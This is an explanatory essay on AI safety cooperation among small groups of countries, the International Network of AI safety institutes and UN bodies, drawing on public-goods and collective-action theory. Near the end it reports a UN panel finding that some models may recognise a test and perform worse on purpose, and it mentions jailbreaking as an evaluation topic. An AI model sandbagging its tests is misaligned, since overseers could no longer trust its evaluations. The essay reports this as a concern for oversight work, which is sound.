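# AI safety cooperation between two or a few countries, and how it complements larger international forums

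## What small-group cooperation on AI safety is, and who takes part

Governments use the term "AI safety" to mean finding and reducing the serious harms that advanced AI systems could cause, whether people misuse the systems or their operators lose control of them. Companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, but people nearly everywhere use them, and harm from an accident or attack can cross borders. Since 2023, governments have cooperated on AI safety simultaneously in pairs, in small selected groups, and in forums open to almost every state. Diplomats and researchers disagree about which format should lead and how far the smaller formats can go before they need the larger ones.

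### Pairs, small groups and open forums

A bilateral arrangement joins two states, or two of their institutes. A minilateral arrangement joins a selected group of three to roughly twenty states for a particular purpose. A multilateral forum is open to all or most states, as United Nations bodies are. Diplomats also use "plurilateral" to mean much the same as "minilateral". The idea that these formats should work side by side dates from the first AI safety summit, where participants backed a research network to complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration" in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

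Small groups differ from larger forums in motive as well as size. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) emphasizes that members of a small group share an interest in one problem and need not share values or a world view. As an example of speed, it cites I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, whose leaders held their first summit less than a year after its formation. It also lists drawbacks: overlapping groups can make conflicting agreements, and nobody enforces voluntary commitments. The World Economic Forum is not a neutral judge, since most of the successes it cites are coalitions it helped to found.

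The line between small groups and larger forums is not always clear. The G7, in which the European Union joins seven wealthy democracies, is the size of a minilateral group, but it is a standing group whose agenda covers far more than a single purpose. The G20 has nineteen states, the European Union and the African Union as members, and the World Economic Forum counts it as minilateral even though those members produce about 85% of world output. The Bletchley summit fits neither category. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, too many for a small group, but they attended by invitation, whereas every UN member sits in the General Assembly by right.

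The European Union makes it harder to count the countries taking part. Under a note to the Bletchley Declaration, "countries" includes international organisations acting within their powers, so the Union can take part as if it were one country. The main technical group in this field, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"), has ten members: nine states and the European Union. France is a member in its own right and also as one of the Union's 27 states. The ten members therefore represent 35 states, 26 of which take part only through the Union's AI Office in Brussels.

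### What an AI safety institute does

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. TIME reported a year later that the institutes were meant to give governments the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced AI systems themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical offices inside government with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers, so they could test a model and publish advice but could not order a company to withdraw it.

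Araujo and colleagues see advantages in that lack of power, because it keeps the institutes small, quick and out of many political fights. It also leaves them dependent on companies for access to models, though companies that refuse a government office risk stricter rules later.

Not every member of the Network matches the description. The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body, since it enforces the EU's AI Act. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is still responsible for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The institutes also differ widely in resources. Araujo and colleagues put British funding at about £100 million until 2030 and American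 funding at $10 million for 2024–25. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations that others had built.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The British institute's early evaluations covered four matters:

- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack;
- whether it could supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, which has harmful as well as good uses;
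- whether it could take long sequences of actions on its own in ways that people would find hard to control;
- whether users could talk it out of its safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking.

In a simpler example, Network members ran a pilot in 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. One topic was "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model that has to answer from a given text invents something the text does not support. In a typical test of this sort, testers give the model many passages, each with a question, and check its answers against the passages. The score is the share of answers that are unsupported. It can shift with the wording of the instructions, the model's settings or the marking rule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded from the pilot that small differences in method can affect the result (*U.S. Department of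 Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International ...*, 2024). Two institutes may therefore report different scores for the same model only because they tested it differently.

Tests for dangerous abilities raise a further difficulty because the test questions can themselves be hazardous. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, summarises the Canadian institute's argument that evaluators should state their aims and methods openly but withhold chemical, biological and cyber data sets and the details of successful jailbreaks. Such material is much easier to share among a few trusted offices than in an open assembly.

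### From Bletchley Park to a network of ten

The Network grew out of a small meeting at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The full summit produced a declaration that both China and the United States joined. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union, without China, met with ten AI companies to discuss the testing of new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which is close to a definition of a minilateral group.

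The same ten countries and the European Union signed the next document in Seoul in May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A UK government press release announced that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch an international network". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is worded more weakly and creates no duties that signatories could enforce against each other. In it, the signatories "articulate our shared ambition" to develop a network and list steps that cooperation "may include", including exchanging evaluations and information about models "where appropriate".

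China also attended the Seoul summit but did not sign its main declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) says the reason is unclear but suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as Western-centred.

Membership changed once more before the Network first met. Germany and Italy had been potential members as signatories in Seoul. But *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place. Germany and Italy have since had a voice in the Network only through the European Union.

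The founding meeting took place in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted a mission statement and chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and including countries at other stages of development. NIST reported that governments and foundations had also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated images, sound and text.

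The list of members has not changed since. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025). AISI named the same ten members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and the Network completed its first guidance document on good testing practice.

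### Five types of arrangement

The Network is one of several formats for cooperation. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation, before the Network first met. The G7 also does its own work on AI through the Hiroshima Process, which Japan began during its 2023 presidency.

The broadest international forums include a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* (2026).

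The newest arrangement is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and so far it consists mostly of announcements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, a new dialogue would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. In mid-November, outside observers were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, 2026). When Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

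| Type | Example | Members | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute pair | UK–US memorandum of understanding (2024) | The British and American institutes | Statement of intent, of a kind that is normally not binding |
| Technical network | The Network (2024) | Nine states and the European Union | Joint mission statement; no treaty |
| Political coalition | G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Union | Political undertakings; voluntary |
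| Rival-power channel | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The United States and China | Leaders' announcement; details open in mid-November 2026 |
| Universal forum | UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity; the Assembly behind the panel has 193 member states | Assembly resolution; findings do not bind states |

None of the five examples in the table is a treaty, so their legal force hardly varies. They differ in who takes part and in what the participants can do together. How much the absent states matter depends on the benefit a group is trying to produce.

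### Three kinds of shared benefit

Economists call a benefit a public good when everyone can enjoy it whether or not they helped to pay for it. The usual worry is free riding: each party leaves the cost to the others, and the good falls short. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the severity of the problem depends on how separate efforts combine. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the efforts of the parties, and X the amount of the good that all of them end up with. He compared three rules:

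- **Additive** (he called it summation): X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution counts.
- **Weakest-link:** X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The smallest contribution sets the level for all.
- **Best-shot:** X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Only the largest contribution matters.

Suppose three states put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The additive total is 16, the weakest-link level is 2 and the best-shot level is 9. If the state contributing 5 raises its effort to 6, the additive total rises to 17 and the other two figures stay the same.

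Each country that shares its records of AI accidents and misuse adds to what the group knows, so a group of ten collects more reports than a pair. Testing models in many languages also benefits from more members, since an institute that tests a model in Korean or Swahili can find problems that an English-language test would miss.

A new test method is a best-shot good. The British institute built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use. Nine inferior frameworks from other institutes would have added little. With goods like this, everyone may wait for someone else to pay, and Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is worse than it is for goods where contributions add up. Japan's plan to adopt other institutes' evaluations relies on others to pay in this way. The plan saves duplicated work and does no harm as long as at least one capable government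 keeps funding the original evaluations.

Containment of a dangerous model is a weakest-link good. Suppose a model gives real help in making a biological weapon. If one developer leaves its weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) open to theft, others can copy them without limit, and every other developer's precautions no longer protect anyone. Hirshleifer's result is more hopeful than intuition suggests, because a party that reduces its effort cannot live off the efforts of the others. If the others all stand at 5 and it drops to 3, the common level falls to 3 for everyone, including itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments in which participants moved in turn. The results strongly supported it, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the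 most under the best-shot rule.

The hopeful result comes from laboratory subjects and may not hold for governments. A party will match the others only if it wants the good about as much as they do and can contribute its share. If one state thinks the danger is exaggerated, or lacks the skill to guard against it, its low level of safety limits everyone's, and extra care by other states cannot make up the difference. The others can only persuade, help or pressure that state.

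The right size of a group depends on how its members' contributions combine. One or two well-funded institutes can supply a best-shot good for the whole world. An additive good grows with each new member, so a small group supplies part of it. A weakest-link good requires everyone able to cause the harm to take part, though that is fewer than the 193 UN members. The Network's ten members include the United States but not China.

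## The view that small groups should do the technical work and larger forums build on it

Several policy researchers who have studied the AI safety institutes propose that a few capable governments first develop tests, compare results and agree on terms, and that wider bodies such as the United Nations then take up the results and give them authority. Supporters say the members of a small group can pool information that they would not publish, reach an agreement that goes beyond one country's interests, and combine resources that none of them has alone. These claims draw on a theory of group size that economists and political scientists developed long before anyone applied it to AI.

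### Why fewer states may achieve more

The theory starts from the American economist Olson's (1965) claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups supply less of a shared benefit than would be best for them, and that the shortfall grows with their size. Olson argued that each member of a large group receives a smaller part of the total benefit, so it has less reason to contribute. One member's contribution also hardly changes the outcome, so nobody notices if it stops. Organising many members takes more resources than organising a few. At the other extreme, in what he called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much that it would provide the benefit even if no one else contributed.

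Olson's first reason is weaker for AI testing than for many other goods, though his others still apply, because governments can share a test report without any of them getting less of it.

The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). He defined it as "governance through great power collaboration", a phrase Falkner (2015) quotes in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*. Critics dislike small groups in this sense because they let powerful states manage affairs. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), Kahler recalled that the United States had built its postwar institutions on the opposite principle. It opposed bilateral and discriminatory deals, which were thought to give powerful states more leverage over weak ones, and it made entry easy enough for poorer states to hope to join.

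The journalist Moisés Naím gave the word a more practical meaning in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in Foreign Policy. He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. This "magic number" would vary by problem. He put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, 21 for nuclear proliferation, and about a dozen for African poverty. Naím expected the countries left out to call his method undemocratic. He replied that a first agreement among a few could be the foundation for a more inclusive one, and that any country willing to follow the rules should be free to join. *Debating "Minilateralism"*, a 2009 post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, complained that Naím and others in the debate had all but ignored questions of law. An agreement among 20 states does not bind the rest,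 even if those 20 account for most of the problem.

Naím's rule selects countries by their effect on the problem. If governments applied it to frontier AI, they would have to invite China at the start. The founders of the Network instead chose partners they were ready to share information with. Falkner finds the same two designs in proposals for climate clubs. Some would include the states whose consent matters most, and others would include only the states that are already willing. A group of willing states agrees more easily but controls less of the problem.

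### Pooling information

Each institute tests only the models that companies give it and hears mainly about accidents in its own country. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that if institutes share results, all of them can understand the risks even when only some have access to the models. Sharing results also keeps institutes from paying for the same test twice.

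A larger group has more information to share, but its members have more reason to hold back because every recipient is another possible leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document. The document has about a 91% chance of staying secret if nine other governments receive it, and about a 15% chance if 192 do. In practice, some governments are more careful than others, and one with poor security can matter more than the number of recipients. States still have reason to prefer small groups, because they can choose partners they trust.

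The importance of group size depends on the information being shared. Adan and colleagues see little risk in sharing how a government set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, what it counts as an AI incident, or the software it uses for evaluations. They expect more reluctance to share details of a model's architecture and techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, since rivals could use both to build stronger systems. A company that voluntarily lets one institute test its model may also refuse if it knows the results will be shared more widely.

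Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole Network access to models before release, because members' cybersecurity varies and one member, the EU AI Office, can regulate the companies concerned. They add that companies probably cooperate with the American and British governments partly because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from those governments that the Network cannot reproduce. Even ten members may therefore be too many for the most sensitive material, in which case the argument for small groups supports cooperation between just two countries.

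### Reaching agreement

Falkner explains why small groups bargain more easily. Negotiators have fewer national circumstances to accommodate and need fewer side deals. They can more precisely trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. They also have less reason to posture for the public at home when they meet behind closed doors.

Unanimous agreement can become much less likely as a group grows. Suppose that a group can adopt a text only if every member accepts it, and that each state independently accepts with probability 0.95. The chance of adoption among *n* states is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 states and about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, for 193 states. For 193 states to have the same 60% chance, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.997.

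This calculation assumes that every state has a veto, that the text is fixed, and that all states are equally likely to accept and decide independently. Real negotiations depart from all of these assumptions. Diplomats rewrite a text until it can pass, which makes adoption more likely but often weakens the content. States also follow their allies and regional groups. If the 193 states formed ten blocs that each decided as one, the chance would return to 60%. The General Assembly can also adopt resolutions by majority. In 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, which began the process of creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. The calculation is therefore a reason to expect difficulty when a text is demanding and needs everyone's consent, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether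 a large body can agree on anything.

Small groups can also fail to agree. If two states each accept with probability 0.5, the chance that both accept is only 25%, well below the chance for the ten like-minded states. Falkner's main criticism of minilateralism is that the number of parties matters less than how far apart their interests are. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty, and a handful of leaders from major emitters then settled on a short accord. Falkner argues that they succeeded because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions. The early trade rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) went further with few participants, but all of them expected to gain from lower tariffs.

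AI testing has one advantage over both cases, which is that governments can agree on how to measure something without agreeing on what to do about it. CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick. Two regulators could use the same test of a model's robustness, meaning its reliability under adverse conditions, and still require different scores. Much about measurement was still unsettled, however. A commentary from the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that experts did not agree on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, or on what counts as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

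A shared test can keep an agreement from serving only one nation's interests, because no government can then choose a test that favors its own companies. This works less well if one member dominates the drafting. CSIS recommends that the United States lead the Network so that it can shape safety practices that will mostly affect American companies. A method negotiated under that leadership might be sound, but other countries would have reason to ask whose interests it served.

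Supporters of the view also disagree about what the small group should agree on. Adan and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of risk outside the Network, because it depends more on values than on evidence. Brookings argued in 2024 that a network of institutes could improve safety only if its members agreed on risk thresholds as well as testing standards. If Brookings is right, technical work cannot stay separate from politics for long, because a threshold determines when a government or company should hold a model back, and countries that use the model but did not help set the threshold will want a say.

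### Splitting the bill and the work

Suppose a test costs 10 and is worth 3 to each state. No state will pay for it alone, since it would lose 7. If three states split the cost, each still loses, paying about 3.33 for something worth 3. If four split it, each pays 2.5 and gains 0.5. Four is therefore the smallest group that would fund the test, which makes it a simple example of Naím's magic number.

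The calculation assumes that the test is worth the same to every state, that the four can agree on equal shares and that organising themselves costs nothing. Its most misleading feature is that it leaves out other states. If the four publish the result, a fifth state gains 3 without paying, six times what each of the four gains. Every state would rather be the fifth, which is the free-riding problem again. A single state that valued the test at 12 would overcome this problem by paying the whole 10 itself, and the group would be privileged in Olson's sense. The British institute's free Inspect software resembles this case.

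Institutes can also save time by specialising. Suppose one institute needs 10 days for a cyber-attack test and 30 for a test in Korean, while a second needs 30 and 10. They spend 80 days in total if each runs both tests, but only 20 if each runs the test it is faster at and shares the result. Of the 60 days saved, 40 come from ending the duplication and 20 from giving each test to the faster institute.

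CSIS recommends this kind of division, with members taking on work according to their expertise, capacity and funding. In 2024 it found that the more established institutes employed only about 20 to 30 people, so dividing the work could save a lot of staff time. The Atlantic Council also suggests sharing datasets and computing infrastructure. But specialisation helps only if the institutes accept each other's results, and the Network's 2024 pilot showed that small differences in method can change a score. Only evidence from past tests can show whether joint tests have found more than separate ones.

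Cooperation also takes up staff time. CSIS warns that the Network could lose focus if every member led a different project, and advises it to do a few projects well. Although the Network is already small, Adan and colleagues suggest working groups of the members with relevant skills, because ten members with different priorities may settle for what the least ambitious will accept.

### What the small group keeps and what it hands on

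Adan and colleagues offer three criteria for choosing joint work. The subject should be urgent and important for safety. It should suit institutes whose strength is technical knowledge. And the institutes should be able to achieve more together than separately. They conclude that evaluations, standards and information sharing meet these criteria especially well.

One of their examples is company safety frameworks, which state the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. Institutes could test whether the precautions work and agree on what a serious framework must contain, so that governments could tell it from a superficial one. The Network does not set formal standards, but its findings could speed up the work of bodies that do.

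They divide the labour this way because each side can supply what the other lacks. The Network would offer technical expertise and faster work, and wider forums would offer legitimacy and inclusion. They suggest that the institutes contribute to the UN's scientific panel and to the international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government began. In his analysis of climate clubs, Falkner distinguishes output legitimacy, which an institution earns by solving the problem, from input legitimacy, which comes from fair and inclusive procedure. In these terms, a small group that works well has output legitimacy but needs wider forums to provide input legitimacy.

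Falkner doubts that a small group can easily win a larger forum's approval for its work. He examined a proposal by the political scientist Robyn Eckersley for a Climate Council of between 8 and 23 states. The council would include the largest emitters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change, and would work out deals for all the parties to the UN climate convention to adopt. He thinks that including the vulnerable countries would reproduce the old deadlock in the council, and that developing countries would resist pressure to approve its deals. A larger forum could adopt a test method more easily than a division of emission cuts, because states can adopt one without giving up much. The same difficulty would arise with any text that required states to restrict what their companies build.

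CSIS shares the general view with Kerry and colleagues, whose essay Brookings published, but the two would organise the work differently. CSIS focuses on one capable network that serves the others. It notes that the diplomats who staff many AI initiatives often lack technical depth. The G7's code of conduct, for example, tells developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but gives little guidance on how, and the institutes could supply the missing tests. CSIS would give more influence to the members that contribute most. It would admit newcomers that can contribute and reach other countries through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies.

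Kerry and colleagues propose a "network of networks" with no single centre, modelled on the internet, in which many overlapping forums work in parallel and the failure of one does not stop the rest. They describe the G7 as an incubator. Japan proposed a study of AI to it in 2016, the OECD took over the work, and 44 countries eventually supported the resulting principles. One such success does not show that results usually spread. Kerry and colleagues give the UN a larger role in helping poorer countries gain infrastructure and skills, because they think a handful of states is not enough for that task.

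The two proposals differ on duplication, which CSIS considers wasteful and Kerry and colleagues consider a safeguard. Either view can be right, depending on the work. Repeating some tests is worthwhile because a second institute working independently can catch errors. Another statement of principles would add very little, since a study cited by Kerry and colleagues had already found 200 sets of AI ethics principles by 2023.

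Both sets of authors work at institutions that receive industry money. Microsoft supported the CSIS report, and Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donors do not influence its findings. Large AI companies would benefit from common tests and may prefer a loose network to a global regulator. This is a reason to look for support from other sources, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

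### Barrett's objection

The economist Scott Barrett made the main theoretical objection to the hope that a small group will grow. No world government can force states to join or keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share an environmental resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, formally proved Olson's idea that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. What counts as small depends on the problem. Sometimes three countries are too many, while cooperation among 200 or so can hold, but only when the gains from it are small.

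A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Ten states can each run a system for investigating and reporting AI accidents. Each system costs its owner 10 and is worth 3 to every state, including the owner. If all ten run a system, each state receives 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20.

Now suppose that only four states take part. Each receives 12, spends 10 and gains 2. The group stays at four because no state would do better by leaving or joining. If one member left, the remaining three would each receive only 9 for the 10 they spend, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain of 2. Each of the six outsiders already receives 12 without spending anything. An outsider that joined as a fifth member would receive 15, spend 10 and gain only 5.

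The next table repeats the calculation for systems of different value, always at a cost of 10.

| Value of each system to every state | Size of the self-enforcing group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all ten take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When each system is very valuable, two of the ten states are enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the other eight benefit without contributing. All ten take part only when there is hardly anything to gain. This is a problem for the view that a few states will begin and the rest will follow, because participation stops growing earliest when wider participation would bring the most.

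Barrett's result weakens the case for small groups on additive goods such as accident reporting, which need many states to act, but leaves it mostly intact for best-shot goods such as test methods. In the earlier example of a test costing 10, the self-enforcing group also has four members, but those four produce the entire test. If they publish it, the six others lose nothing by staying out. The simplified case also assumes that states are identical and interested only in their own material gain. A government that cares about its reputation, or expects to need its partners on other matters, may join even when it would not gain materially.

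### Benefits for members only

Defenders of small groups answer Barrett by proposing to give members something that outsiders do not receive, which economists call a club benefit. In the accident-reporting case, an outsider gets 12 without joining and would gain 5 as a member, so it will join if membership brings a private benefit worth more than 7. For the shared test, a fifth member would contribute 2 and a tenth only 1, so a much smaller private benefit could keep all ten in the group.

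Supporters cite the GATT as evidence that clubs can grow. It began with 23 countries, and by April 2015 its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 161 members. Falkner attributes the growth largely to benefits the club could withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, access to markets and a procedure for settling disputes. He does not expect the same in climate policy, because no club can limit a stable climate to its members. Clubs can also punish outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members, and nearly every state joined. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that strong trade restrictions may not be credible or legitimate, and prefers to break a large problem into separate, linked agreements. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, writing in the journal *Climate Policy*, conclude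 that it is still untested whether such clubs can overcome free riding.

Offering benefits only to members suits AI safety better than climate, because institutes can withhold early test results, secure tools, unpublished methods and a say in what the group tests next. These benefits would attract a country with a new institute and few specialists, but would appeal much less to a country with its own advanced models and testers, whose precautions matter most. Falkner similarly thought climate clubs were unlikely to win over or coerce large emitters.

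The reply also conflicts with the rest of the view, because larger forums such as the UN panel cannot build on results that the small group reserves for its members as a reward for joining. The group could reduce this conflict by publishing its general methods and reserving only the hazardous test questions and jailbreak details, which it would have to withhold from the public anyway.

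## The view that forums open to every state should lead

UN officials and the Chinese government, among others, object to a few governments designing the tests and everyone else approving them later. They want forums that any state can join to set the direction from the start. Most of the dispute is about which kind of forum should lead, since the UN's own scientific panel on AI describes a UN platform as complementary to the smaller groups.

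### A say for those who bear the risk

The main argument for this view appears in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, where the organisers of a new annual UN meeting on AI wrote that countries with advanced AI industries had designed most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had had the least say. The argument rests on the principle that people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it to accept and who must guard against it. Even if the rules work well, the excluded countries can reasonably object, just as villagers below a dam can object that nobody consulted them even if the dam holds.

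Figures in the scientific panel's first publication, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), support the complaint. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Some harms fall on people developers hardly test for. Between 7 and 9 million people speak Tigrinya in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and neither country belongs to the Network. Machine translation in Tigrinya has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

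The principle supports giving the people affected a say, which does not require giving every government an equal seat. Saint Kitts and Nevis has the same vote in the General Assembly as India despite its far smaller population, and a government may not speak for the users in its country who are most at risk. UN bodies can also leave people out. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a commission that the UN launched in July 2026. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the UN's scientific panel, signed an open letter of protest.

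### Enforcing rules where people use the models

A rule about AI often has to work in countries that had no part in building the model. According to the United Nations panel, anyone can download an open-weight model, and after its release the developer cannot recall it and has almost no means of preventing misuse. Police, banks and regulators in the user's country must then deal with the harm. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that might use mobile-money services and local languages, a pattern that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit. Accident reporting also depends on the government of the country where the accident happens. If that government had no say in what counts as an accident, it has less reason to use scarce staff time to look for accidents.

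The argument is weaker for rules that apply before a model is released. If a rule requires a developer to test a model first, the developer's own government can enforce it without anyone else's consent.

Acceptance also achieves little without trained people. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Governments seem aware of this. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN organisers received before their meeting, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that all governments steer would therefore probably spend more time on training and access to computing power than on the dangers that the institutes study. Supporters can reply that a small group has no right to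 set those priorities for everyone else. But a reader who thinks that frontier models could soon cause a catastrophe will see the change of agenda as a serious drawback.

### Dangers that a club cannot contain

The coverage argument applies to weakest-link dangers, which a club cannot contain if it leaves out a capable country, however well its members behave. By the panel's figures, China produced 35 of the 107 notable models of 2025. China is outside the Network, and so are Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates, which also have developers working on open-weight models.

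The same figures limit the argument. The United States and China together produced 94 of the 107 models, or 88%, so a forum that added every other state would bring in few additional developers. Even those few matter for a weakest-link danger, but the argument is nowhere near requiring every UN member to take part. It supports including more states in the case of open-weight models, since people anywhere can retrain a downloaded model for malicious purposes.

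An open forum brings the capable states together, but membership doesn't make them careful either, and someone still has to persuade the least cautious ones to do more.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel publishes one report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects as it sees fit. Its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel runs no tests of its own and has no right to see a company's models.

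The panel's 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. The list must balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the first panel, according to a United Nations (2026) notice.

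The 40 members come from 37 countries, and 22 members are from countries that the Network does not represent, including China, Russia, Iran and India. Eight members are from Africa, where Kenya is the only country in the Network. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days of discussion a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary.

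Both bodies must keep to non-military matters. The panel concluded that its mandate excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. This somewhat weakens the coverage argument, because a universal forum that cannot discuss military AI leaves out part of the danger said to require universal membership.

By late 2026 each body had completed one round of work. The panel's members wrote their preliminary report in three months, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) recounts, and released it on 1 July. Several of its findings bear directly on the institutes' work:

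- Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.
- Companies set their own thresholds for withholding a model, and nobody outside verifies them.
- Some models may recognise a test and perform worse on purpose.

Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Britain initiated, the panel also wrote that policymakers need evidence before they act but may receive it too late. On this point at least, the universal body built on work that a smaller group had started, as supporters of small groups say it should.

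The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs then reported four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are that AI holds great promise along with wide-ranging risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit. So many governments could agree on these statements because hardly any would dispute them, but for the same reason the statements give little guidance on what to do.

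The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the second Dialogue is to meet in New York that May. The Dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, it may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

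### Pax Silica and the fear of blocs

Supporters of open forums also worry that governments could build a small, trusted group for one purpose and then use it for another. The countries outside may respond by forming their own group, and smaller states may have to choose between the two. That would make the countries outside the first group harder to recruit.

Their main example is Pax Silica, a coalition on technology supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

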